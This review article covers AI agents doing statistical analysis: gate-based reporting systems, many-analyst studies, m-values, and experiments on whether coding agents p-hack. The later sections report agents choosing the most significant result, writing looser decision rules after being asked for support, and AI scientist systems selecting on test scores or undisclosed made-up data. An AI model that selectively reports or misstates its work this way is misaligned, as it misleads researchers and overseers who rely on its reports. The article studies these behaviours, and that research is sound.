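For the power gate, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 175 people in each group at a significance level of 0.05. The stability gate normally uses 24 analyses, covering every combination of adjusting or not adjusting for skull volume, adjusting or not adjusting for site, three ways of handling outliers and two types of regression. At least 15 must give a significant result in the right direction. Only 12 of the 24 adjust for site, so a real effect that appears only after that adjustment would fail, even though the confounder gate may have required the adjustment. A plan can avoid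 this by declaring a different set of analyses.

The researcher chooses one of three reporting standards before seeing results. Screen, for exploration, requires the multiplicity and confounder gates. Replicate adds the replication gate. Full requires all five gates, and a claim can be labelled "confirmed" only under Full. A withheld claim gets a label such as "fragile" or "under-powered" and a list of the gates it failed.

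### Revising a withheld claim

The agent may propose new analyses after a failure, within limits. One withheld claim was that older people with normal cognition have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. This is well established, but the analysis was flawed because the plan did not adjust for which version of FreeSurfer, an image-processing program, had processed each scan. Four versions had been used, and the version was associated with age.

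CONFIRM passed this diagnosis to GPT-5.5, which proposed three revisions. The first added the software version as a covariate. The second also limited the sample to people aged 65 or over, and the third instead tested a pattern across six brain regions. A validator rejected the second because the age limit was not among the permitted subgroups. It also rejects any revision that changes the predictor, direction, datasets or thresholds, or drops a covariate. The first and third revisions passed every gate on the original data, then passed again on holdout data that the search had not used.

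Each revision adds to the number of tests. For a claim that began with one declared test, the threshold after three rounds of five proposals would be 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. CONFIRM rechecks earlier successes against the final count, so an agent cannot benefit from finding its result early.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise the same 215 withheld claims with three kinds of feedback. With CONFIRM's diagnosis, 70 revisions passed on the search data, compared with 54 when the model critiqued its own work and 49 when it learned only that the claim had failed. Of the revisions they tested on holdout data, 17% passed with the diagnosis, 9% with self-critique and 7% with notice of failure alone. The diagnosis also took half as many model calls as self-critique, but the same share of original claims, 11%, led to at least one successful revision with either method. The low holdout pass rates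 are a good reason to treat any result of such a search as exploratory.

### NeuroClaimBench

Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with fixed plans and data, to test decisions about reporting. It includes 150 negative controls, built so that the correct outcome is to report no finding. In 42 of these, the groups come mostly from different scan sites. Another 42 report the best of many tests without correction, and 42 use randomly shuffled diagnoses. In 21 the sample is too small, and in 3 the effect does not replicate.

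CONFIRM was compared with four other decision methods. The first was the fixed rule from *VERITAS* by Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026). The second was a panel that used prompts and a voting rule from NeuroClaw. GPT-5.5 played a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert, and all three had to agree. The third was a single GPT-5.5 judge, and the fourth was a filter that accepted any result with p < 0.05 in the predicted direction in every cohort.

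The panel is only a small part of NeuroClaw. *NeuroClaw Technical Report* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running long imaging workflows reproducibly. The paper's benchmark uses GPT-5.4 to grade an agent's planning, tool use and code, but does not test which findings deserve reporting.

All methods received the same evidence, including whether scan site was associated with the groups. The table gives the percentage of claims each method accepted. The first two columns show false support, the share of claims that a method accepts but should withhold. The last two columns cover 15 claims that published research does not support and 31 that it does.

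| Method | Negative controls | Literature-unsupported claims | Literature-supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38 | 40 | 65 |
| NeuroClaw panel | 23 | 13 | 48 |
| Single judge | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Significance filter | 28 | 13 | 52 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3 | 40 | 61 |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1 | 13 | 48 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0 | 13 | 48 |

CONFIRM rejected every site-confounded control under all three standards, while the other methods accepted between 79% and 100% of them. Scanners differ in how they render the same brain, so if most patients attended one hospital and most healthy volunteers another, a difference between scanners can look like an effect of disease. The fixed rule and the filter do not check for this. The single judge and the panel were given the association between hospital and diagnosis but usually accepted the claim anyway.

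Almost all of CONFIRM's advantage comes from this one kind of flaw. According to the published percentages, the NeuroClaw panel and the significance filter each accepted only about one of the other 108 controls. The filter also did about as well as Full on the literature claims. A filter that required significance in two cohorts and adjustment for scan site might therefore have matched the whole system.

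Wei and colleagues also ran ablations that removed one gate at a time from the Full standard, and the results are consistent with this. Removing the confounder gate raised false support on the controls by 24 percentage points, and removing the replication gate raised false support on literature-unsupported claims by 26 points. Removing the multiplicity or stability gate changed nothing, and removing the power gate added one point on the controls. However, the gates overlap, so a gate that looks redundant may be catching claims that another gate also catches. For example, a shuffled diagnosis will usually fail the multiplicity, stability and replication gates.

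### Controls that break the gates' own rules

CONFIRM scored perfectly on the controls, but most of them break the same rules that its gates check. For example, the plan for a site-confounded control leaves out site, and the confounder gate withholds any claim whose plan leaves out a site variable associated with the groups. The score therefore shows that the code works as intended, but not how CONFIRM would handle a flaw that its designers had not thought of.

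The results for the language models are more informative because nobody designed those judges around the controls. But they don't show whether a judge explicitly told to reject unadjusted site differences would do as well as the gate.

The confounder gate also covers only site, scanner, field strength and software version. People with dementia may move more during a scan, and movement can make brain structures look smaller. If this happened in both ADNI and OASIS-3, the hippocampus claim could pass all five gates with an exaggerated effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gates "does not establish biological truth".

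Researchers who compare drugs using health records have tried a similar system on a fairer set of controls. *Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers see a result only if the analysis passes diagnostics with thresholds set in advance. One diagnostic requires that at least half of the patients could plausibly have received either drug. Others cover sample size, differences between the treatment groups, and whether the patients in the analysis resemble those the researchers want to learn about.

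One study ran 11,716 comparisons of blood-pressure drugs on outcomes that neither drug was expected to affect, such as an ingrowing nail. Without bias, about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should have wrongly indicated a difference, but 15.2% did. Only 13.9% of the analyses passed every diagnostic, and among those, 3.9% of the intervals wrongly indicated a difference.

These controls are better evidence that gates can work because their bias came from real patients and prescribing, including confounders that the databases did not record. Nobody built them to break a particular rule. The drawback is that 88.5% of the study's 471,321 analyses failed at least one diagnostic. The experiment also could not show how many real effects the diagnostics would hide, because it used only comparisons with no expected effect. Conover and colleagues warn that the diagnostics depend on their inputs.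 If the model of who gets which drug omits an important reason for prescribing, the two groups of patients can look more alike than they are.

### Withholding real findings

NeuroClaimBench can give some idea of how many supported findings a reporting standard might withhold. Its full literature set, which adds claims about patterns across the brain, has 51 claims supported by published research and 19 unsupported claims. The Full standard withheld 59% of the supported claims.

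CONFIRM may have been right to withhold some of those claims, since published effects are often exaggerated or false. Of the 30 withheld claims, 26 (87%) failed to replicate in the second cohort, and 73% failed the multiplicity gate. But a real effect can also miss significance in a second cohort by chance. If each cohort has 80% power, both will detect a real effect only 64% of the time. A withheld claim may therefore still be true, as the ventricle claim illustrates.

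The Full standard also accepted two of the 19 literature-unsupported claims (11%), compared with four (21%) for the single judge. These counts are too small to establish a difference, and CONFIRM's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

Language models helped decide which claims count as supported. Two assessors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each read a fixed set of PubMed records for every claim, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as arbitrator, and neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels. All three models agreed on 44 of the benchmark's 96 labels, the arbitrator and one assessor agreed on 15, and only the two assessors agreed on the other 37. Another 221 claims had too little direct evidence for a label and do not count towards the scores.

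Models share many errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears, and the experts reviewed labels that models had already proposed. The single judge and the NeuroClaw panel also used GPT-5.5, so any shared bias might have favoured CONFIRM's competitors. CONFIRM accepted none of the three unsupported claims in a stricter, more reliable set of labels, but such a small sample provides very little evidence about its error rate.

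Retesting claims on holdout data avoids the problem of labels. Wei and colleagues let CONFIRM write and run 289 plans, of which the Full standard confirmed 74. They could retest 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones on new participants. Of the retested confirmed claims, 25% passed the Full standard again and 63% passed the replication gate, compared with 3% and 15% of the retested withheld claims. CONFIRM's decisions therefore helped predict which claims would hold up. Much of the gap between 25% and 63% came from small samples, because 39 of the 65 confirmed claims failed the power gate on the new data and 22 of those passed everything else.

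### Auditing an existing agent

CONFIRM can also check another agent's work. Wei and colleagues added it to the NeuroClaw panel and required claims to pass both. False support on the negative controls fell from 23% to 0%, and CONFIRM passed every literature-supported claim that the panel had accepted. It could not recover any supported claims the panel had rejected, since a second check can only remove claims.

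The agent has to revise its analyses to find more claims. In another experiment, the NeuroClaw-based agent wrote 280 plans of its own, and CONFIRM withheld 200 of them. Revising those 200 with CONFIRM's diagnosis raised the share of all 280 plans with support on holdout data from 5.7% to 8.9% (about 25 plans), while revising them through self-critique raised it to 6.4% (about 18).

This kind of audit requires a record of the analysis and a plan that was fixed and timestamped before the results were known. Many agents log their code but do not commit to a hypothesis first. CONFIRM could rerun such an agent's final analysis but could not verify that the agent chose its hypothesis before seeing the data.

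## The case for reporting the range of possible analyses

In Brain Researcher's audit of 480 schizophrenia analyses, the answer depended on the measure of connectivity. Under a single answer key like P-Bench's, some of these analyses would have to count as wrong. Other researchers think that such analyses are often all defensible, and that it is misleading to choose one to report and leave out the rest. Agents make it easy to search through analyses for one to report, but they can also run the alternatives and record them all.

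The first evidence for this view came from studies of human researchers. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. No two teams made the same major decisions, and the recorded decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the results. In drug safety research, too, the estimated effect of a drug on a given outcome can change direction with the study design and database.

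Biomedical researchers had partly automated this kind of reporting before agents arrived. *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* (2021) describes software that refits a model with many different sets of adjustment variables and records how the association changes. Its developers had used the method to prioritise more than a million correlations between gut microbes and human traits. The software mainly varies the model, whereas an agent can also vary the outcome, the exclusions and the data cleaning.

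### AI analysts on three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had agents repeat this kind of study. None of their three datasets is biomedical.

| Data | Question | Choices that differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards in football | Do referees give more red cards to players with dark skin? | Linear or logistic regression; how to group observations when calculating standard errors |
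| A randomised trial with programmers | Does AI assistance make coding tasks take longer? | Structure of the model; treatment of zeros; adjustment variables |
| American election surveys | Do people who watch more TV news show a tighter link between ideology and policy views? | Number of adjustment variables; type of regression; standard errors; which years to combine |

The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things. They used four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five personas, which are instructions that give the agent a point of view. One persona was neutral, one had the agent doubt the hypothesis and one had the agent believe it. The other two told the agent to search for supporting analyses, and the more extreme of these told it to find the strongest possible support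 by any means.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). Even among the runs that passed, estimates from the election surveys ranged from negative to positive. Runs under the most extreme persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. Whether a persona merely believed or doubted the hypothesis made only a modest difference.

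The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme persona, compared with 23% of neutral runs. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have done better work as an analyst, or it may have missed the same errors as an auditor that it made as an analyst.

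Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football study and let them decide whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. A detailed specification can therefore leave little room for disagreement, although the test covered only one team.

### Opposite beliefs and acceptable methods

Miao, Pritchard and Zou steered their agents more gently. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph that stated a belief, such as that coffee is good for health, and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result. For each of four questions, they ran 20 agents with each of two opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

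Two of the questions are clearly biomedical. One was whether coffee affects health, which the agents tested with data from the NHANES survey. Agents that favoured coffee reported more positive effects than those that opposed it. The other was whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria, Firmicutes and Bacteroidetes, affects body mass index, which they tested with data on 5,912 people from the American Gut Project. Agents that believed in an effect reported larger ones than sceptical agents did, and the same was true for the third question, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health. The paper shows the size of these gaps in charts and gives figures only for the fourth question, which used the immigration data.

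Forty-two teams of human researchers with clear anti-immigration or pro-immigration views estimated how much welfare support changes when the percentage of immigrants rises by one point. The two sides' estimates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap according to Miao, Pritchard and Zou. On a shuffled dataset with no real link between immigration and welfare support, the agents still differed by 0.8 points. The gap was near zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and widened further when they chose their final model.

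Most of these analyses looked acceptable to reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). Reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a typical paper gives, and looked for an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Before the review, another agent had checked each analysis and corrected its standard errors where necessary, so the pass rates do not describe the agents' unaided work.

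The reviewers also often disagreed about which analyses were sound. The AI reviewer and the expert majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who each passed three analyses in four at random would agree about 62% of the time. The reviews support the claim that reviewers can seldom detect a selected result from the report alone, but they are weaker evidence that every analysis that passed was correct.

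### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

If a report cannot show whether its result was selected, readers need to know what the other analyses would have found. Miao, Pritchard and Zou measure this with the m-value, which shows how extreme the reported claim is among plausible analyses of the same data. Let t₀ be the reported result, usually a z-score (here the estimate divided by its standard error), and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones. Then:

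m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The formula doubles the smaller tail probability, so that unusually low and unusually high results both count as extreme. If the claim's direction was fixed in advance, a researcher can use one tail without doubling it.

Nobody can list every plausible analysis, so Miao, Pritchard and Zou estimate the distribution of T with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

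1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the same data, and the system logs every model they fit, including those they would not have reported.
3. Other agents check and repair each analysis, and a reviewer rejects any with a serious error.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution.
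5. The share of that distribution at least as extreme as the reported result gives the m-value.

Suppose a paper reports that coffee improves health, with a z-score of 2.8. If 6 of 200 sampled analyses give 2.8 or more, the one-sided m-value is 6/200 = 0.03. The default two-sided version doubles this to 0.06, so a report should state which version it uses. If the 200 analyses were independent, the true one-sided value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.06. But they might come from only two agents, because one agent logs about 100 analyses, and each analysis is influenced by the ones before it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

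A small m-value means that a result is unusual among the sampled analyses of the same data, whereas a small p-value means that the result would be unusual among new samples of people, analyzed the same way, if there were no effect. One human team's analysis of immigration had a z-score of −12.2, which gives a p-value far below one in a trillion, but its m-value was 0.03. A small m-value is not evidence that an effect exists, and a large one does not show that the claim is true.

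For the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 logged models remained after quality control and review, at a cost of about $100. The central 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The corresponding range of effect estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. The choice of immigration measure affected the results most. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country usually gave negative results, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Reporting this pattern tells readers more than saying only that the result is fragile.

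Miao, Pritchard and Zou then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value that low, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by humans. This interpretation assumes that the agents' distribution fairly represents what an honest human might have done.

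### Which analyses the agents sample

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) points out that a researcher can change an m-value by changing the personas. Adding a persona with extreme anti-immigration views would add strongly negative results to the distribution, which could make an unusual result look ordinary even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. Someone who wants a reassuring m-value could exploit this, so the personas, models and prompts need to be fixed before anyone calculates it.

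The choice of model made little difference in one check. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. Newer models may make a larger difference. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment on a corrected version of the immigration data. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones, similar to the original results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

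This is reassuring for anyone worried that a user's politics will influence an analysis, but it weakens Agentic Bootstrap, which relies on personas for much of its variety. Newer agents can also still select results. When Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna look for a compelling finding in the same data, it tried six measures of welfare support and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.012). Compared with 811 analyses by other GPT-6-Luna agents, this result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. A large m-value therefore does not rule out p-hacking, because an agent can select a result for its significance even when many other analyses would give something similar.

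Models also share habits that changing the persona may not reveal. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a task on financial markets that 164 human teams had already completed. The AI's estimates generally varied less than the human teams' estimates, and on the more complex hypotheses they were also shifted relative to them. The main cause was the choice of statistical model. To measure change over time, the AI usually fitted a straight-line trend, while the humans divided more evenly between trends and average relative changes. The AI also rarely removed outliers or used daily data. Other OpenAI models made similar choices. Huang, Menkveld and Yu call these departures AI errors, but stress that the AI is not necessarily wrong.

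*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found some of the same habits in 150 Claude agents that analysed ten years of trading in an American share fund. All 150 fitted a trend, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of human teams had used on a similar task, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Methods also differed between model families. All 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with the variance ratio, while 87% of the 100 Sonnet agents used another statistic. Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their volume results. Those that used dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found a fall of 4.6%.

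These habits could also explain the 13.5%. If the human and AI z-scores followed bell curves with the same centre, but the AI spread was three-quarters of the human one, about 14% of human analyses would have an m-value below 0.05 even with no selective reporting. This simple model can't fully explain the results, because it also predicts that about 5% would fall below 0.01, and only 1.8% did. But about a fifth of the human analyses in the immigration study used a type of model that the agents never tried. A small m-value may therefore reflect differences between people and software as well as selective reporting.

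Asking agents to discuss their work does not solve this. After written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of Gao and Xiao's agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same type of measure. Much of this convergence was imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

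### When the unusual analysis is right

An m-value gives more weight to analyses that agents try often, and the most common analysis is not always the best. GPT-5.5, for example, used an unsuitable Cox model on one GeneBench-Pro problem. If most agents did the same, the correct analysis would fall in the tail of the distribution and receive a small m-value, and a reader who treated that as a warning would distrust a correct result.

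Part of the spread may also be avoidable. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace some of the disagreement between human teams to three pitfalls that analysts could learn to avoid. Vague questions can also cause disagreement. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a study in which several epidemiologists analysed the same data, later researchers found four different interpretations of the question in the football study. The question "Does coffee affect health?" is at least as vague. If one agent studies blood pressure and another studies liver disease, their different results do not show uncertainty about either effect. But the gap between opposing personas remained when Miao, Pritchard and Zou made every agent estimate the same quantity, so vagueness is not the only cause.

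Gao and Xiao propose judging analysis choices before anyone sees the results. One agent reads a study's data and code and lists the possible choices. A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to calculate significance. A fixed script then runs a grid of analyses built mainly from the valid options, and another agent reviews the code. Each valid analysis counts once, regardless of how often agents choose it.

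They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, running 1,755 analyses at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. The direction of the published effect usually held up better than its significance. For two papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction. The code review also found errors that would have produced plausible numbers, such as an invalid permutation test that an agent had labelled a randomisation test.

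This method suits biomedicine better than counting agents' votes, because a statistician or clinician can inspect the list of options and object to one. But a model still decides which options are valid, and the list omits any choice that no agent proposes. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) warn in *ForkSCOPE* that fixed lists of choices can miss real ones and so understate uncertainty. Their software extracts the choices from the code of finished analyses and lets a person correct the result. It can recover choices missing from the reports, but only those that some analyst has already made.

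### A bias that every analysis shares

Even a complete list of valid analyses would not remove a bias built into the data. NHANES records people's diet and health at about the same time. If some people give up coffee because they feel ill, coffee drinkers will look healthier even if coffee does nothing. Agents could change the outcome, the age limits and the adjustment variables and find the same association every time. The conclusion that coffee improves health would then be wrong despite a tiny p-value and a large m-value.

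The review that decides which analyses are plausible does not screen out limitations that they all share. For the immigration question, reviewers were instructed not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same survey would have. That is fair when the aim is to compare analyses, but it means that agreement between them does not rule out a shared limitation. Researchers could look for one by running the same range of analyses on an outcome that coffee should not affect. Conover and colleagues did this for blood-pressure drugs, using ingrowing nails as the outcome. If most of the coffee analyses also found a benefit for the unrelated outcome, the original agreement would probably reflect a bias in the data.

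## Whether agents select analyses for significance without being told to

How much effort is worth putting into sealed plans, gates and m-values depends on how agents behave by default. If an agent tends to report the most significant of its attempts without being told to, every automated analysis needs protection, but if it does so only on request, the main risk comes from users.

Experiments have produced different results, partly because they tested different situations. A user may give neutral instructions, hint at the result they want or openly ask for a significant one. A developer may also build a system that rewards publishable findings, whatever the user says. Most of the evidence comes from social science and machine learning.

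### Neutral instructions

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested this question directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). They gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. They ran 640 sessions using eight prompts that varied in framing and level of pressure, an average of ten sessions for each combination of study, prompt and agent. Both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, according to a summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026).

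Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, fitted its models and then had to choose one of three verdicts on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy: supported, not supported or not testable.

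Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. About a fifth of Claude Code's estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. A typical run therefore had about ten results that an agent looking for support could have selected. Yet only two of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with three of Codex's runs and 8 of the 72 human teams.

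These results are reassuring, but the "neutral" instructions were stricter than that label suggests. They told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, required a plan before any analysis, and included the rules "Do not tune results" and "Report failed models". Someone who uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question usually gives no such instructions. The studies that Asher and colleagues used also had published null results, which might have been in the models' training data.

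There is less evidence from biomedicine. In the POPPER experiments, a general coding agent made no false claims on shuffled gene data, but it also rarely found real effects.

### A user who hints at the answer

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment after telling each agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wanted tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views.

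The verdicts changed a little more. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three. With only 20 runs per group, the true change in Claude Code's support rate could be anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 30 percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial effect.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou did find that assigned beliefs shifted agents' estimates on the same question. Their agents fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first and reported every model they fitted. The two studies also used different language models, and Gunsilius and colleagues found that the effect of beliefs was weaker in newer ones. Running the same language model under both procedures would show whether the procedure or the language model made the difference.

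A published paper can also act as a hint. In a companion study on reproducing social-science findings, Alizadeh and co-authors gave agents the original paper along with the data and code. This modestly improved the agents' overall performance but introduced bias on tasks where reproduction was impossible. Biomedical agents often search the literature before analysing data, so they may pick up an expected answer even if the user has none in mind.

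### An open request for support

The agents in the study by Asher and colleagues refused direct requests for significant results and described such requests as scientific misconduct. Some other framings weakened these refusals, and the results then shifted most in studies whose design left the analyst more freedom. By that standard, an observational cohort with hundreds of variables is more exposed to such shifts than a randomised trial with one registered outcome.

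Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents a milder instruction to find support, telling them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent judged the hypothesis supported under each instruction.

| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

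The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative changed far less, from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. For Codex, the share of significantly negative estimates went from 23.4% to 24.7%.

The share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the request did not steer Codex's choice of models. But fewer positive results would also suit a user who wants negative ones, so the fall is at least as consistent with steering. It could also be due to chance.

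### How a verdict can change when the estimates do not

Suppose an agent tests whether a drug relieves six symptoms and finds a significant improvement in two of them. The drug has failed if the plan requires improvement in at least four symptoms, but it has succeeded if any one is enough. If the plan doesn't specify how many must improve, the agent can report either conclusion from the same six estimates, and someone who checks only the numbers will find nothing wrong.

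The immigration question also had six outcomes, and Alizadeh and colleagues think Claude Code's verdicts changed mainly because it less often wrote down a rule for reaching a verdict from the six estimates. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring four of the six estimates to be significantly negative. When the agent was looking for support, eight plans did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

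Missing rules cannot fully explain the supportive verdicts. Of the 20 plans, 18 led to a supportive verdict, including at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 plans with a rule led to a supportive verdict. A written rule gave little protection when the agent wrote it after receiving the request.

In one run, the agent wrote its own rule for deciding whether the hypothesis was supported. It declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant. But all 18 came from overlapping survey data, so a chance pattern in the sample could have pushed most of them the same way. In another run, the agent's planned primary test was not significant, and the agent used a looser count instead. The person who sets the question can prevent this by supplying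 the decision rule before the agent begins.

Humans have the same problem to some degree. Among the 73 teams that analysed the immigration data, the share of each team's test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Balani and Panda gave a language model finished statistics to interpret, so it could change how the results were described but not the analysis. They combined four kinds of synthetic result with four instructions and collected 480 responses. Another model compared each response with the correct interpretation and flagged only five for presenting a result too favourably, although a quarter of the prompts had asked for the strongest possible positive case.

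The model also erred when told to be brutally critical, casting doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to search for significance in a study too small to settle the question, it described the result wrongly all 30 times, mostly by calling it a clear null, the opposite of what the user wanted.

These last two figures are uncertain because the judging model also marked nearly all of the same responses as having the right conclusion in the wrong tone. A response cannot both reach the wrong conclusion and be wrong only in tone, so the labels in these two groups contradict each other. Human readers should check the labels before anyone relies on the percentages.

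### Rewards for publishable results

Even if an agent runs every analysis honestly, the system it belongs to can still select which results to report. AI scientist systems, which automate whole research projects, typically produce several candidate experiments, score them and write up the one with the highest score. If the score depends on how good the results look, the system will favor results that look good by chance, even though no user asked it to.

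*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented machine-learning task. Machine-learning researchers develop a method on training and validation data, then measure its final accuracy on separate test data. Choosing between methods by their test scores inflates the reported accuracy, much as reporting only the best of several p-values overstates significance.

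The researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound selection rule would still have made the same choice. Both systems instead tended to favour candidates with high test scores, even when their other results were weak.

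The study found that neither system trained on the test data or showed signs of choosing the more favorable of two accuracy measures. But some runs used only part of the data provided, or made up new data, and did not disclose this in the finished paper.

The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easier datasets when it could see the best published score for each of the 20 available. The easiest of five difficulty levels then accounted for 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. It made these choices before running any experiments, so it was not selecting among its own results. A biomedical agent that did the same might choose a cohort because earlier studies had found strong effects in it.

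Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may choose datasets more sensibly. The test-score problem arises because the scoring step has access to the test results, so a better model could still select on them unless the developer withheld them. The equivalent fix in biomedicine is to decide which analyses to write up without seeing their p-values, or to write up all of them.

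Imitating the published literature could have a similar effect. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political-science journal articles and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. A system rewarded for resembling published papers would therefore almost never be rewarded for a null result. Gunsilius and colleagues created a situation close to this when they asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding, and it reported the clearest of six measures.

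A large collection of agent-written papers could show how often agents select analyses for significance without being told to. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an analysis of 651 papers from a Social Catalyst Lab project in which agents evaluate public programmes using real data and no human guidance. In a post reproduced on Personal Learnings, the economist Scott Cunningham writes that the agents describe their findings cautiously and honestly.

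An agent can describe the best of twenty results modestly, so careful prose is weak evidence that it didn't select. The p-values would be more informative. Without selection, about as many should fall just below 0.05 as just above it. A surplus just below would suggest that agents kept working until they reached the threshold. Reviewers could then check the logs for discarded attempts.

### Mass-produced papers from public health data

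People often cite the many similar papers based on NHANES, the American health survey, as a sign of what AI can do to the biomedical literature. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a health condition and found 341 published since 2014. There were about four a year until 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

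Depression was the most frequently studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant association with a different factor or a variant of one already studied. None corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the false discovery rate across all 28, only 13 associations remained significant.

That figure depends heavily on the correction method. It comes from the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is strict because it allows for any kind of dependence between tests. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28 associations, since every p-value was below 0.05. Both corrections cover only the published associations, and nobody knows how many others researchers tested and dropped.

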